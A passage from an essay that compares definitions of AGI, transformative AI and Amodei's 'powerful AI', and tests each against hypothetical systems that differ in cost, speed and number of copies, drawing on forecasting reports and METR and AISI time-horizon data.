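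The Metaculus event doesn't have to come first, though. AI Impacts wrote about "machines" in the plural, so a thousand specialised machines, each the best and cheapest at one occupation, would satisfy its definitions, but Metaculus's "unified" clause would exclude them. A version of Abundant that did every job better and more cheaply than people would also fail Metaculus's Turing test if its developer had trained it always to admit that it was an AI. The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, told respondents to disregard tasks on which being human is itself the advantage.

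There is some evidence that forecasters respond to differences of this kind. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median date of 2060 for a system that could pass the conversation, exam, programming and Atari tests. In a follow-up survey by Hadshar and the institute, superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance by 2070 of "cheap AI systems" that can fully substitute for human labour, or of an equally profound transformation by AI. The groups were not identical, since about 33 people had given dates for the tests and 78 answered the follow-up. The milestones also differed in more than cost, because replacing all human labour is much harder than passing four tests. Even so, people from the same pool gave very different forecasts for two milestones that could both be called AGI in a headline.

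## Transformative AI: definitions by effect

Definitions of transformative AI describe a change in the world, whereas the Metaculus criteria and the AI Impacts definitions describe what a machine can do. Most definitions of transformative AI don't specify what kind of system causes the change. Holden Karnofsky wrote the best-known one in 2016 for Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving), which was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He wanted a term that would include AI with an enormous impact even if it lacked many human abilities.

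### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first defined transformative AI by its effect: it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This sets no condition on the system itself. Because it leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

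- AI systems that can fulfil "all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided by humans" in developing a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that can do, unaided, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of world wages in 2016, "for costs in the same range as what it would cost to employ humans".
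- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology that is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Only the description about jobs mentions cost. Costly fails it because it costs a hundred times a professional's wage. The other three test systems do only cognitive work, so they can pass only if such work accounts for more than half of world wages. If it does, Scarce and Abundant pass. Slow passes only if cognitive work that can wait accounts for more than half of world wages on its own.

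The number of copies doesn't affect whether an AI fits the description, which concerns the tasks it can do and not how many people it could replace. Scarce's hundred copies do 876,000 hours of work a year, worth about $44 million at professional wages, which is too little to cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

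### An AI scientist at any price

Karnofsky gave no reason for leaving cost out of the description of AI scientists. A plausible reason is that a discovery only has to be made once, and its value depends on how many people use it rather than how many hours it took. An hour of bookkeeping, by contrast, is worth roughly what a bookkeeper charges for it. A technology that added 1 percent to a world economy of $100 trillion would be worth $1 trillion a year, enough to cover $100 billion in research costs in about five weeks.

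Could Costly then qualify as an AI scientist? Suppose the decisive technology takes 10,000 scientist-years of work, or 20 million hours. Using Costly would cost $100 billion, which the discovery might well justify. But equally able human scientists would cost $1 billion, so there would be little reason to use Costly unless human scientists were unavailable.

A better test case is a system that can discover something people cannot. A single machine might run for five years, cost $100 billion in total, and design an energy source so cheap that it remakes the world economy. Once people credited the energy source with the change, the machine would fit Karnofsky's description regardless of its cost, its speed or the lack of a second copy.

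The description is even broader if read literally, because the technology has to bring about a real transition, but the AI only has to be capable of doing the scientists' part. If human scientists developed the energy source, and Costly could have done so in their place, Costly would count without having done any research. Karnofsky expected AI with such abilities to speed up research dramatically in practice. That is reasonable to expect of Abundant, but spending $1 billion a year on Costly would add the equivalent of only a hundred researchers.

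Karnofsky's later definition, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on his blog Cold Takes, begins with "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". It then focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This leaves less room than his earlier definition for a brilliant machine that can work on only one problem at a time, because such a machine doesn't automate all of those activities.

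### How large the effect must be

Many readers underestimated the change Karnofsky had in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser suspected this was partly because people talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and usually mean something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions.

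This fits awkwardly with one of Karnofsky's own examples of transformative AI, a speed-up of science comparable to the Scientific Revolution. By Muehlhauser's measures, the Scientific Revolution was a far smaller event than the Industrial Revolution. Even if it helped cause the Industrial Revolution, that effect took more than a century to appear.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the term "transformative AI" covered too wide a range of changes, so they divided it into three levels. At every level, the change is practically irreversible, meaning no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

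| Grade | Reach of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One important domain | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | The nature of civilisation | Agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Only the highest grade matches Karnofsky's definition. An expensive or scarce system could reach the lowest grade most easily, because a government might pay almost any price for a military advantage, and a few machines might be enough to provide it.

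Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defined the grades by AI's potential to cause such change. The research group Convergence Analysis quotes their definition of the middle grade but uses its own stricter definition, AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". A system that could transform society but has not left the laboratory meets only the first definition.

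### The economists' growth threshold

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) propose a numerical threshold. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, transformative AI increases the growth of total factor productivity "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages".

Output per hour of work can rise because workers become more skilled or have more equipment. Total factor productivity, as RAND explains, is the part of the rise that remains after economists subtract those two effects. If, for illustration, it has historically grown by 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. At those rates, the output from a given set of inputs doubles in 14 to 23 years instead of 70. The exact threshold is somewhat unclear because "at least 3 to 5 times" leaves open whether a fourfold rate is enough, and an increase *by*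 three times the average would strictly mean a rate of 4 percent, not 3.

A productivity threshold is sensitive to cost. Costly costs a hundred times a professional's wage for the same work, so replacing people with it would lower productivity. Abundant would raise output, but perhaps not all of the gain would count towards the threshold. If statisticians treated its chips as equipment, they would attribute part of the extra output to more capital per worker and not to total factor productivity. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors list more abundant cognitive labour as one way AI could reach the threshold, so they presumably meant to include systems like Abundant.

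The same economists don't always use a growth threshold. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek instead borrow a description of AI that mentions millions of fast copies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) compares transformative AI to the Industrial Revolution "but with far greater speed and scope". Forbes (2026) quotes a public statement, which the three economists helped to organise, that similarly predicts a change "unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

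"Speed" here means how fast the economy changes, not how fast the model runs. A slow model could change the economy quickly if enough copies ran at once, and a fast one could take decades to have much effect if few firms adopted it.

### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", also written for Open Philanthropy, translated Karnofsky's comparison into a growth rate. World economic growth rose from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to about 1 percent after 1850. Cotra therefore defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Since the economy currently grows 2 to 3 percent a year, it would have to grow 20 to 30 percent a year, doubling in less than four years.

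This is a far higher bar than the economists' threshold, and some scenarios for transformative AI also fall short of it. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. Spread over four years, that gain would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth.

The words "everywhere it would be profitable" make the definition depend on cost. Costly would be unprofitable wherever a professional could do the same work, so it would barely affect growth. The clause is less clear about Scarce, which would be profitable in millions of offices but can serve only a hundred at a time. Scarce might be transformative if the definition assumes wide use despite the shortage of copies, but otherwise it would have almost no effect.

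Cotra's definition leaves the design of the software open. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, she said this helps communicate what matters. For concrete planning, she usually pictured one model, or a cluster of similar models, automating enough tasks to speed up growth by that much.

To estimate a date, Cotra projected computing power, which is easier to project than economic growth. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, the method treats computing power as the main bottleneck. It estimates how much would be enough to train a transformative model, and then when that much might become available. In one family of estimates, the model needs about as many operations for each second of its own thinking as the human brain uses in a second.

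That assumption also affects the cost of running the model. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, an hour of the model's work would cost $2 at an H100 chip's advertised speed, or about $12 at the utilisation Erdil estimated. So Cotra's estimates assume AI that is much cheaper than a professional. If the first sufficiently capable system made thousands of attempts at every task, as Costly might, the estimated date could be correct for when AI gains the abilities but years too early for when it affects growth.

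### Davidson's "readily"

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy builds on Cotra's method and is more explicit about adoption. Davidson considered using growth rates as milestones because they are easy to measure, but noted that AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed any effect on GDP. He instead used the share of cognitive tasks that AI can handle, weighted by each task's economic value in 2020.

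Davidson defines AGI as AI that could "readily" perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. AI can readily perform a task if it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and reorganise their work so that AI can do it, and if they could do so within a year by making it a priority. Scarce and Abundant pass this test. Costly fails because organisations would lose money by using it, and Slow fails because it can't do live work.

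For AI to readily *automate* a task, there must also be enough copies to replace everyone who does it. A hundred copies are enough to show that AI performs accountancy as well as a professional, but too few to automate it. The difference between "perform" and "automate" therefore separates Scarce from Abundant, which most definitions of AGI treat alike.

Davidson mainly forecasts how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. His best guess is three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than four months and a 10 percent chance of more than 20 years. Workers receive roughly half of the world's GDP of about $100 trillion, so the 20 percent starting point corresponds to about $10 trillion a year. Davidson called the choice of 20 percent fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving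 cars, might be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already be close to transformative.

### From effect to cost, speed and copies

Davidson states conditions on profit and on the number of copies. Most other definitions by effect don't, but one can argue that they imply such conditions anyway:

1. A change comparable to the industrial revolution takes an enormous amount of work.
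2. AI must do much of that work.
3. To do it, the AI must run in many copies, at high speed, or both.
4. Somebody must find the work worth paying for.

The third premise is the easiest to check. At $50 an hour, Davidson's $10 trillion buys 200 billion hours of work a year, or about 23 million for every hour that passes. A fleet of N copies, each working at s times human speed, therefore needs

N × s ≥ 23 million.

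Even Abundant, which would do the work of 20 million people, falls slightly short of automating a fifth of cognitive work. Slow would do the work of 20,000 people and would need more than a billion copies to meet the threshold. Scarce, with its hundred copies, would have to work 230,000 times as fast as a person. The condition applies only to speed multiplied by number of copies, so a definition by effect doesn't fix either one.

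Surveillance depends on volume in the same way. If a government wanted AI to spend one minute a day on the messages of each of 100 million people, it would need 1.7 million hours of work a day. Slow could do less than a third of that, while Abundant could do all of it with about 0.35 percent of its capacity. Costly could do it for $8.3 billion a day.

The fourth premise is true, but it limits cost less than it might seem to. Where AI replaces workers, nobody will pay much more for it than the workers' wages for long. Supplying 200 billion hours of work a year with Costly would cost $1,000 trillion, ten times world GDP. But a buyer may pay more than the wage if no human can do the work, and governments routinely buy security without expecting a profit. In general, buyers will pay up to what the result is worth to them, which equals the wage only when a person could supply the same result.

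The single decisive discovery is a counterexample to the second premise. Spreading cheap energy would take a vast amount of work, such as building power stations and redesigning factories, but human workers and ordinary machines could do all of it. The AI would only have *precipitated* the transition, which is all Karnofsky's first definition requires. The definition therefore does not strictly imply low cost, high speed or many copies, since one slow and very expensive machine could meet it.

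How much this matters depends on whether one discovery could have such an effect, which there are good reasons to doubt. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine changed civilisation as fundamentally as the agricultural revolution did, so the discovery would have to be much bigger than either. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, concludes that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, but that automating research might not be enough by itself. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that even unlimited intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and human adoption. Jones concludes that AI able to do a broad range of research tasks matters more than AI that is superhuman at a few.

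Definitions based on growth rates come closer to excluding the discovery. Suppose that after 30 years it had made world output twice what it would otherwise have been. Annual growth would rise from 3 percent to about 5.4 percent while the technology spread, and then fall back. Cotra's threshold is at least 20 percent a year, which would multiply output about sixfold in ten years. A single invention could hardly sustain that unless it also sped up further invention, as the microscope did in biology on a much smaller scale.

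The strictest definitions rule out the exception directly. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a report on an expert survey, defines transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. That can't happen without a large supply of AI labour, whatever the AI discovers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and could, "if implemented", automate all labour. Under this definition, the AI must be able to replace everyone but doesn't have to actually do so.

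The table applies five of these definitions to the four test systems, with their fleets limited to the stated sizes. It again assumes that cognitive work earns more than half of world wages.

| Definition | Costly | Slow | Scarce | Abundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, jobs | No | Only if enough work can wait | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson, readily perform all cognitive tasks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
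| Davidson, readily automate 20 percent | No | No | No | Just short |
| 2019 survey, half of useful work | No | No | No | No |
| Cotra, tenfold growth | No | No | No | Not by replacing workers alone |

The last entry for Abundant depends on what work its owner gives it. Its labour is worth about $8.8 trillion a year, which would be a one-time increase of roughly 9 percent in world output. If the owner used it only for research, it would do several times as much research as the world's human researchers, and the effect on growth would depend mainly on how much Jones's bottlenecks limited it.

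By contrast, any of the four could in principle qualify as an AI scientist, since all can do what a professional scientist does. Slow would take the longest, needing about 114 years for a project that fills ten years of a scientist's working time and in which each step depends on the last.

### Recognising transformative AI in time

It can take a very long time to tell whether a technology meets a definition by effect. Karnofsky's AI scientist qualifies only if its technology "ultimately" gets the credit for a transition, and historians say the industrial revolution in Britain lasted about a hundred years. People who lived through its first decades could not have known that it would qualify. Credit is also hard to assign when many technologies improve together. If growth rose tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same, economists could reasonably disagree about whether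 software was the cause.

Official statistics might not show much of AI's effect at first. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that general-purpose technologies can need large investments in reorganisation, which statistics initially miss, before productivity visibly improves. GDP also leaves out free digital services, so it could still understate AI's effect later.

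The date also depends on decisions about how the AI is used. Suppose Abundant exists in two otherwise identical worlds, but the law in one forbids it to practise medicine, law or accountancy. It might be transformative only in the world without the ban. Acemoglu and Lensman, whose work the same review describes, show that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. If a definition requires the effect to have occurred, such caution would delay the date at which AI counts as transformative, even though the systems that prompted the caution already existed.

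Muehlhauser deals with the delay by allowing that an impact may be more or less "locked in" before it happens. Epoch AI's definition, which Convergence Analysis quotes, similarly covers AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". Such wording gives an earlier date but requires estimating an effect that nobody has observed. The phrase "if deployed widely" also implies a system that the world can afford to deploy. Spending the whole of world GDP on Costly would buy only 20 billion hours of work a year, about what ten million people do.

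## Definitions that name speed and number of copies

Some definitions describe the machine itself rather than its effects, and specify its speed, its number of copies, or both. The oldest of these, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), is also the first known use of the term AGI. It covers AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

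### Gubrud's definition and its successors

Gubrud, writing about arms races, thought people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and resist fighting senseless wars. A military that no longer depended on human brains could act without delay or refusal.

"Speed" in Gubrud's definition has to mean the speed of the whole system. He noted that electronic components already carried signals a million times faster than neurons, so any computer in 1997 would have met a condition on the speed of its parts. The speed condition may also be redundant, because his examples of military and industrial work include piloting an airplane, which a slow system could not do.

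Gubrud also discussed copies and cost, but outside the definition. He pointed out that a factory could copy such a machine "in numbers limited only by manufacturing capabilities", without 20 years of schooling for each copy. He also expected computers to match brains "on a per-cost basis" within a few decades. Since his definition requires neither, Costly and Scarce both qualify, provided "usable" doesn't mean affordable.

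Later definitions mostly dropped speed. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and it became the title of a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The book describes AGI in terms of self-understanding, self-control and the ability to solve new problems, but doesn't mention how long the solutions take. OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's levels, which METR quotes alongside Gubrud's wording, don't name speed either. *A Definition of AGI* is an exception because it scores speed.

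### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

A system can outdo people by being faster, more numerous or cleverer, and a single threshold for "better than humans" merges the three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, whose editors include Pablo and Leo, summarises his definitions:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*). An example would be a software copy of a scientist's brain that ran a thousand times as fast as the original and did a year's thinking in under nine hours.
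- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system (Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*). Companies and governments are collective intelligences on a smaller scale. A company with a billion well-organised AI employees might be a superintelligent one.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom's analogy is the difference between humans and other animals. Giving a chimpanzee more time, or more chimpanzees to work with, would not produce a proof in algebra.

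*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, compares these to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. It also points out that large organisations tend to be slower than their own members. For example, a company may design far cleverer procedures to stop shoplifting than any one employee could, but it might take months or years.

The third definition, quality superintelligence, includes a minimum speed. A single machine that could prove theorems no mathematician could ever prove, but thought 50 times more slowly than a person, would not meet this definition or either of the other two.

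Bostrom argued that each of the three forms of superintelligence is best at different tasks but could eventually create the others. For example, a fast enough mind could use its extra time to design a better one. Which form comes first may therefore make little difference in the long run, but it matters a good deal for forecasting when superintelligence will arrive, because the three could arrive years apart.

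### Amodei's "powerful AI"

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a definition that includes both speed and number of copies. He prefers the term "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" imprecise and burdened with hype. His essay is about what could happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so he needed a definition to mark the start of that period. Powerful AI, as he pictures it, has these properties:

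1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
2. It can use everything available to a person working remotely, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, and does so more skilfully than the most capable people.
3. It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
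4. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The resources used to train it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at "roughly 10x-100x human speed". The physical world, or other software, may slow it down.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with groups of them specially trained for particular jobs.

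Amodei summarizes the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In Bostrom's terms, the list combines better minds, faster minds and a great many minds working together.

### What the speed figure measures

The figure of 10 to 100 times human speed comes from comparing how fast AI systems and people read and write. In a footnote, Amodei says that AI systems could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. If a page has 500 words, an adult needs about two minutes to read it and 12 minutes to type it, so the AI is about 60 times faster at reading and 36 times faster at typing. Amodei adds that larger models tend to run slower and better chips tend to make them faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

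By this measure, models of 2024 already met the speed condition. But the rate at which a model produces text says little about its wall-clock speed on a task. If a task that takes a person an hour needs T tokens, one after another, then working at s times human speed takes

s × T / 3,600 tokens per second.

For GPT-5 on software tasks, where T is between 100,000 and 1 million, working at ten times human speed requires between 280 and 2,800 tokens per second. A model that writes a page in 20 seconds is 36 times as fast as a person typing, but it produces only about 33 tokens per second. At that rate, the same tasks would take between 50 minutes and more than eight hours, so the model could still be slower than a person at the job.

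Slow is an extreme case. At 107 tokens per second, it would write a page in about six seconds, three times as fast as the systems in Amodei's footnote, but it would still take 50 times as long as a professional to do the same work. The definition is stricter than the footnote because it refers to the speed of actions, and a system that reasons for hours before each action does not act quickly. I think this stricter reading is closer to what Amodei meant, but the footnote is the only support he gives for the number.

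Thinking faster doesn't remove the delays from experiments and other people. Suppose a biology project takes a human team 20 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks of waiting for cells to grow. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes less than three days, but the cells still take 20 weeks to grow, so the project finishes only about twice as fast.

Amodei also expects limits on how much AI can speed up biology, because cells and animals "run at a fixed speed", each experiment often depends on the one before, and clinical trials have to wait for patients and regulators. He guesses that powerful AI would make biology progress about ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of discoveries into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many things would have to work the first time. This tenfold speedup is at the bottom of the speed range for a single copy,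 even with millions of copies at work. He thinks most major discoveries in biology are independent of each other, so many projects could run at once, but each would still need its own series of experiments.

### What the definition implies about cost

None of the six properties is a price. The fifth does limit cost, though, because the copies have to run on the resources that trained the model. If those resources cost H dollars an hour and have to run N copies, each copy can cost at most

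H / N dollars an hour.

For example, a training cluster of a million H100 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, costs $2 million an hour. If it runs a million copies, each copy costs at most $2 an hour. If each copy does ten hours of professional work every hour, the equivalent of an hour of human work costs at most 20 cents. If a copy instead writes at the footnote's rate and needs as many tokens as GPT-5, the maximum is between $1.67 and $17, well below the $50 an hour that a professional costs.

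The maximum cost of running each copy is an odd limit because it depends on the size of the training cluster. A developer with ten times as many chips could qualify with a model that costs ten times as much to run. If a developer found a way to train the same model on a tenth of the chips, it could run only a tenth as many copies on them, and the model might fail to qualify because its training was more efficient.

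Amodei comes closest to discussing cost when he writes about jobs. Even if AI did everything better than people, he writes, it might remain "inefficient or expensive at some tasks", and people would still find work doing those. He expects this to remain true for a little while after powerful AI arrives, until AI becomes so cheap that it no longer is. So he does not assume that powerful AI will be the cheaper option for every task.

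### Trying the definition on particular systems

Suppose a system has all the other properties and can run a million copies, but each works at human speed. Under a strict reading, the definition excludes this system because it is at least ten times too slow. The footnote measures speed by reading and writing, so the system would pass that test if it did those two things fast enough. It also fits the summary well, since a million people with the minds of Nobel laureates would be enough to populate a country.

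A system that works at 50 times human speed but can run only ten copies does not meet the definition under any reading. It does the work of 500 people, which is closer to a research institute than a country. But it could finish some work much sooner than the million slower copies could. If a problem in pure mathematics would take a team of ten people ten years, with each step depending on the last, the ten fast copies would solve it in about ten weeks. A million copies at human speed could work on 100,000 such problems at once, but might need the full ten years to finish any of them.

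The table compares these two systems with the four test systems, assuming all six are as intelligent as Amodei requires. It counts a million copies as "millions".

| System | Copies | Speed on tasks | Equivalent number of people | Powerful AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, many copies | 1,000,000 | 1× | 1,000,000 | Only by reading and writing speed |
| Fast, few copies | 10 | 50× | 500 | No |
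| Costly | As many as money can buy | 1× | Depends on budget | No |
| Slow | 1,000,000 | 1/50× | 20,000 | Only by reading and writing speed |
| Scarce | 100 | 1× | 100 | No |
| Abundant | 1,000,000 | 20× | 20,000,000 | Only with a very large training cluster |

Costly fails because a million copies would cost $5 billion an hour, far more than any training cluster costs. Abundant also fails. Each copy costs $100 an hour to run at full speed, so a cluster of a million H100s could run only 20,000. Even if the operator slowed every copy to ten times human speed, a million copies would need 25 million H100s. With the smaller cluster, and with speed measured by pages per minute, Slow would count as powerful AI and Abundant would not. This undesirable result comes from combining a loose measure of speed with a strict rule about which chips to count.

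Amodei might reasonably object to such a literal reading. He introduced the list as what he had "in mind" and acknowledged room for disagreement. But people now use the phrase in forecasts and policy arguments, where it matters which systems it covers.

### Restatements in 2026

Amodei repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), with the conditions on speed and copies unchanged. He then asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of, say, 50 million geniuses suddenly appears.

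The new illustration makes the speed less clear. Amodei writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", which is above the range in the definition. In the same sentence, he writes that the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, which is the bottom of the range. It is also unclear whether the figure of 50 million already accounts for speed. If it does, the country could consist of five million copies working at ten times human speed. If it doesn't, 50 million copies at that speed would do the work of 500 million people.

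In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei again used the terms "Powerful AI" and "country of geniuses", but linked to the 2024 essay instead of repeating its list. He thought powerful AI was likely if performance kept improving with more computing for another year or two. Readers who don't follow the link would not learn that this forecast depends on how many copies a cluster can run.

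### Advantages and drawbacks

Amodei's definition covers most of what determines how much a new AI system would change the world. A genius-level model limited to a hundred copies would be a remarkable scientific achievement, but it would not put many people out of work or give a government a workforce the size of a country. Unlike a definition of transformative AI, Amodei's can also be applied before the effects appear. An outsider who knew a model's abilities and how many chips each copy needs could count the developer's chips and work out whether the model qualified.

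A drawback of including speed and number of copies in the definition is that one term then covers several separate achievements. Two developers could have identical weights, and only the one with the larger cluster would have powerful AI. A forecast of powerful AI also has to cover both research progress and chip production, and if the date slips, the definition alone isn't enough to tell which of them fell behind.

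A definition that counts copies suits some purposes, such as export controls. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", and he argues that the United States should not sell them to China. An export ban can work even if China's best model is as clever as America's, because it limits how many copies China can run. The definition is less suited to a rule about a model's safety, since whoever steals the weights can move them to a bigger cluster. Amodei also mentions that a government could seize a data centre on its territory and use the AI inside.

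The dangers Amodei lists also require different numbers of copies. Mass unemployment would take millions, but a terrorist group might need only one copy to help it design a weapon. He describes powerful AI as the level that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. Yet in the June essay, when he still thought powerful AI was a year or two away, he wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already "scrambled" cybersecurity around the world and that AI models had become tools of strategic importance to nations.

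## What follows when cost is left open

Most definitions of AGI would accept Costly, the test system that equals a professional but costs $5,000 an hour. A company could therefore announce AGI, correctly, while employers still had every reason to hire people instead. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the way developers now improve their models makes such a start more likely. His argument has five steps:

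1. For years, developers improved models mainly by training larger ones on more data. Training cost a great deal, but running the finished model was fairly cheap.
2. Models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest practical gains, so developers turned to inference. They let a model reason for longer each time somebody uses it.
3. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every task. Each tenfold increase in inference can make a task up to ten times as expensive.
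4. The first system to match people at a job may need a great deal of inference, so it may cost more than the people it matches.
5. Employers would then keep the people, and reaching human level would change little until the cost fell.

Ord presents the last two steps as possibilities, not predictions. Under the older expectation, a human-level system would be cheap from the start. Its owner would immediately make large profits and could spend them on chips to run more copies, which would make more profit. A system that costs more than a human worker can't start that cycle.

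"Human level" is an imprecise term, because AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Ord therefore takes one job at a time and asks whether the first system to do it better than people costs more or less than a human worker's wage.

### The thirtyfold example in dollars

Ord's example comes from the first reasoning models. In one comparison, a reasoning model generated about 30 times as much text before answering as the ordinary model it was built on. The extra training added only about 1 percent to the total training cost. That training improved performance somewhat by itself, but the longer reasoning improved it much more.

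Suppose the ordinary model cost $100 million to train and uses $5 of computing to attempt an hour of professional work, but usually fails. The reasoning version succeeds and cost only $1 million more to train, but it uses $150 of computing for each hour of work, three times the professional's wage. If a developer supplies 20 million hours a year, its running costs rise from $100 million to $3 billion. Selling more hours doesn't reduce the cost of each one.

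Ord also offers a rule of thumb that, on many reasoning benchmarks, a model needs about 100 times as much inference to solve 80 percent of the problems as to solve 20 percent. If an attempt costs $1 at the lower level, each solved problem costs $5 on average. At the higher level, an attempt costs $100 and each solved problem costs $125 on average.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks excludes cost by design. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records their times. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve relating success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

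AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, but a systematic error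 in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

When Ord asked METR for cost data, its staff explained that the headline figures are meant to show the best performance a model can reach, regardless of cost. METR lets a model keep using tokens until more tokens no longer improve its performance, and sometimes well beyond that point. The total spent is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum cost of that performance.

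A horizon of 27 hours is compatible with almost any price. At $50 an hour, a professional would charge $1,350 for a 27-hour task. Even if the customer can recognise failures for free, the model is cheaper per completed task only if an attempt costs less than $675, because it fails half the time. With horizons growing tenfold a year, the cost per hour of human work stays level if the cost of an attempt also grows tenfold, and doubles each year if the cost of an attempt grows twentyfold.

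### How much of the progress comes from larger budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the first part of Ord's argument by giving the same models different token limits. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering benchmarks by about 25 percent. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, the best current models had an 80 percent time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

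The larger budget makes the model capable of much longer tasks. But if the model used the whole budget at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million tokens, the cost per hour of human work would rise from $25, half the professional's wage, to about $71, well above that wage. These are high estimates, because many of the tokens an agent uses are text it rereads, which usually costs less than text it writes.

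Budgets also affect how fast AI appears to improve. For models released over the past year, the AISI trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. But even with every model held to 2.5 million tokens, an earlier AISI estimate had the horizon doubling every 4.7 months. Models have therefore become much better at using the same number of tokens, and Ord's argument explains only part of the progress. Some newer models cost more per token, however, so fixing the number of tokens doesn't fix the cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) conclude from price data that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

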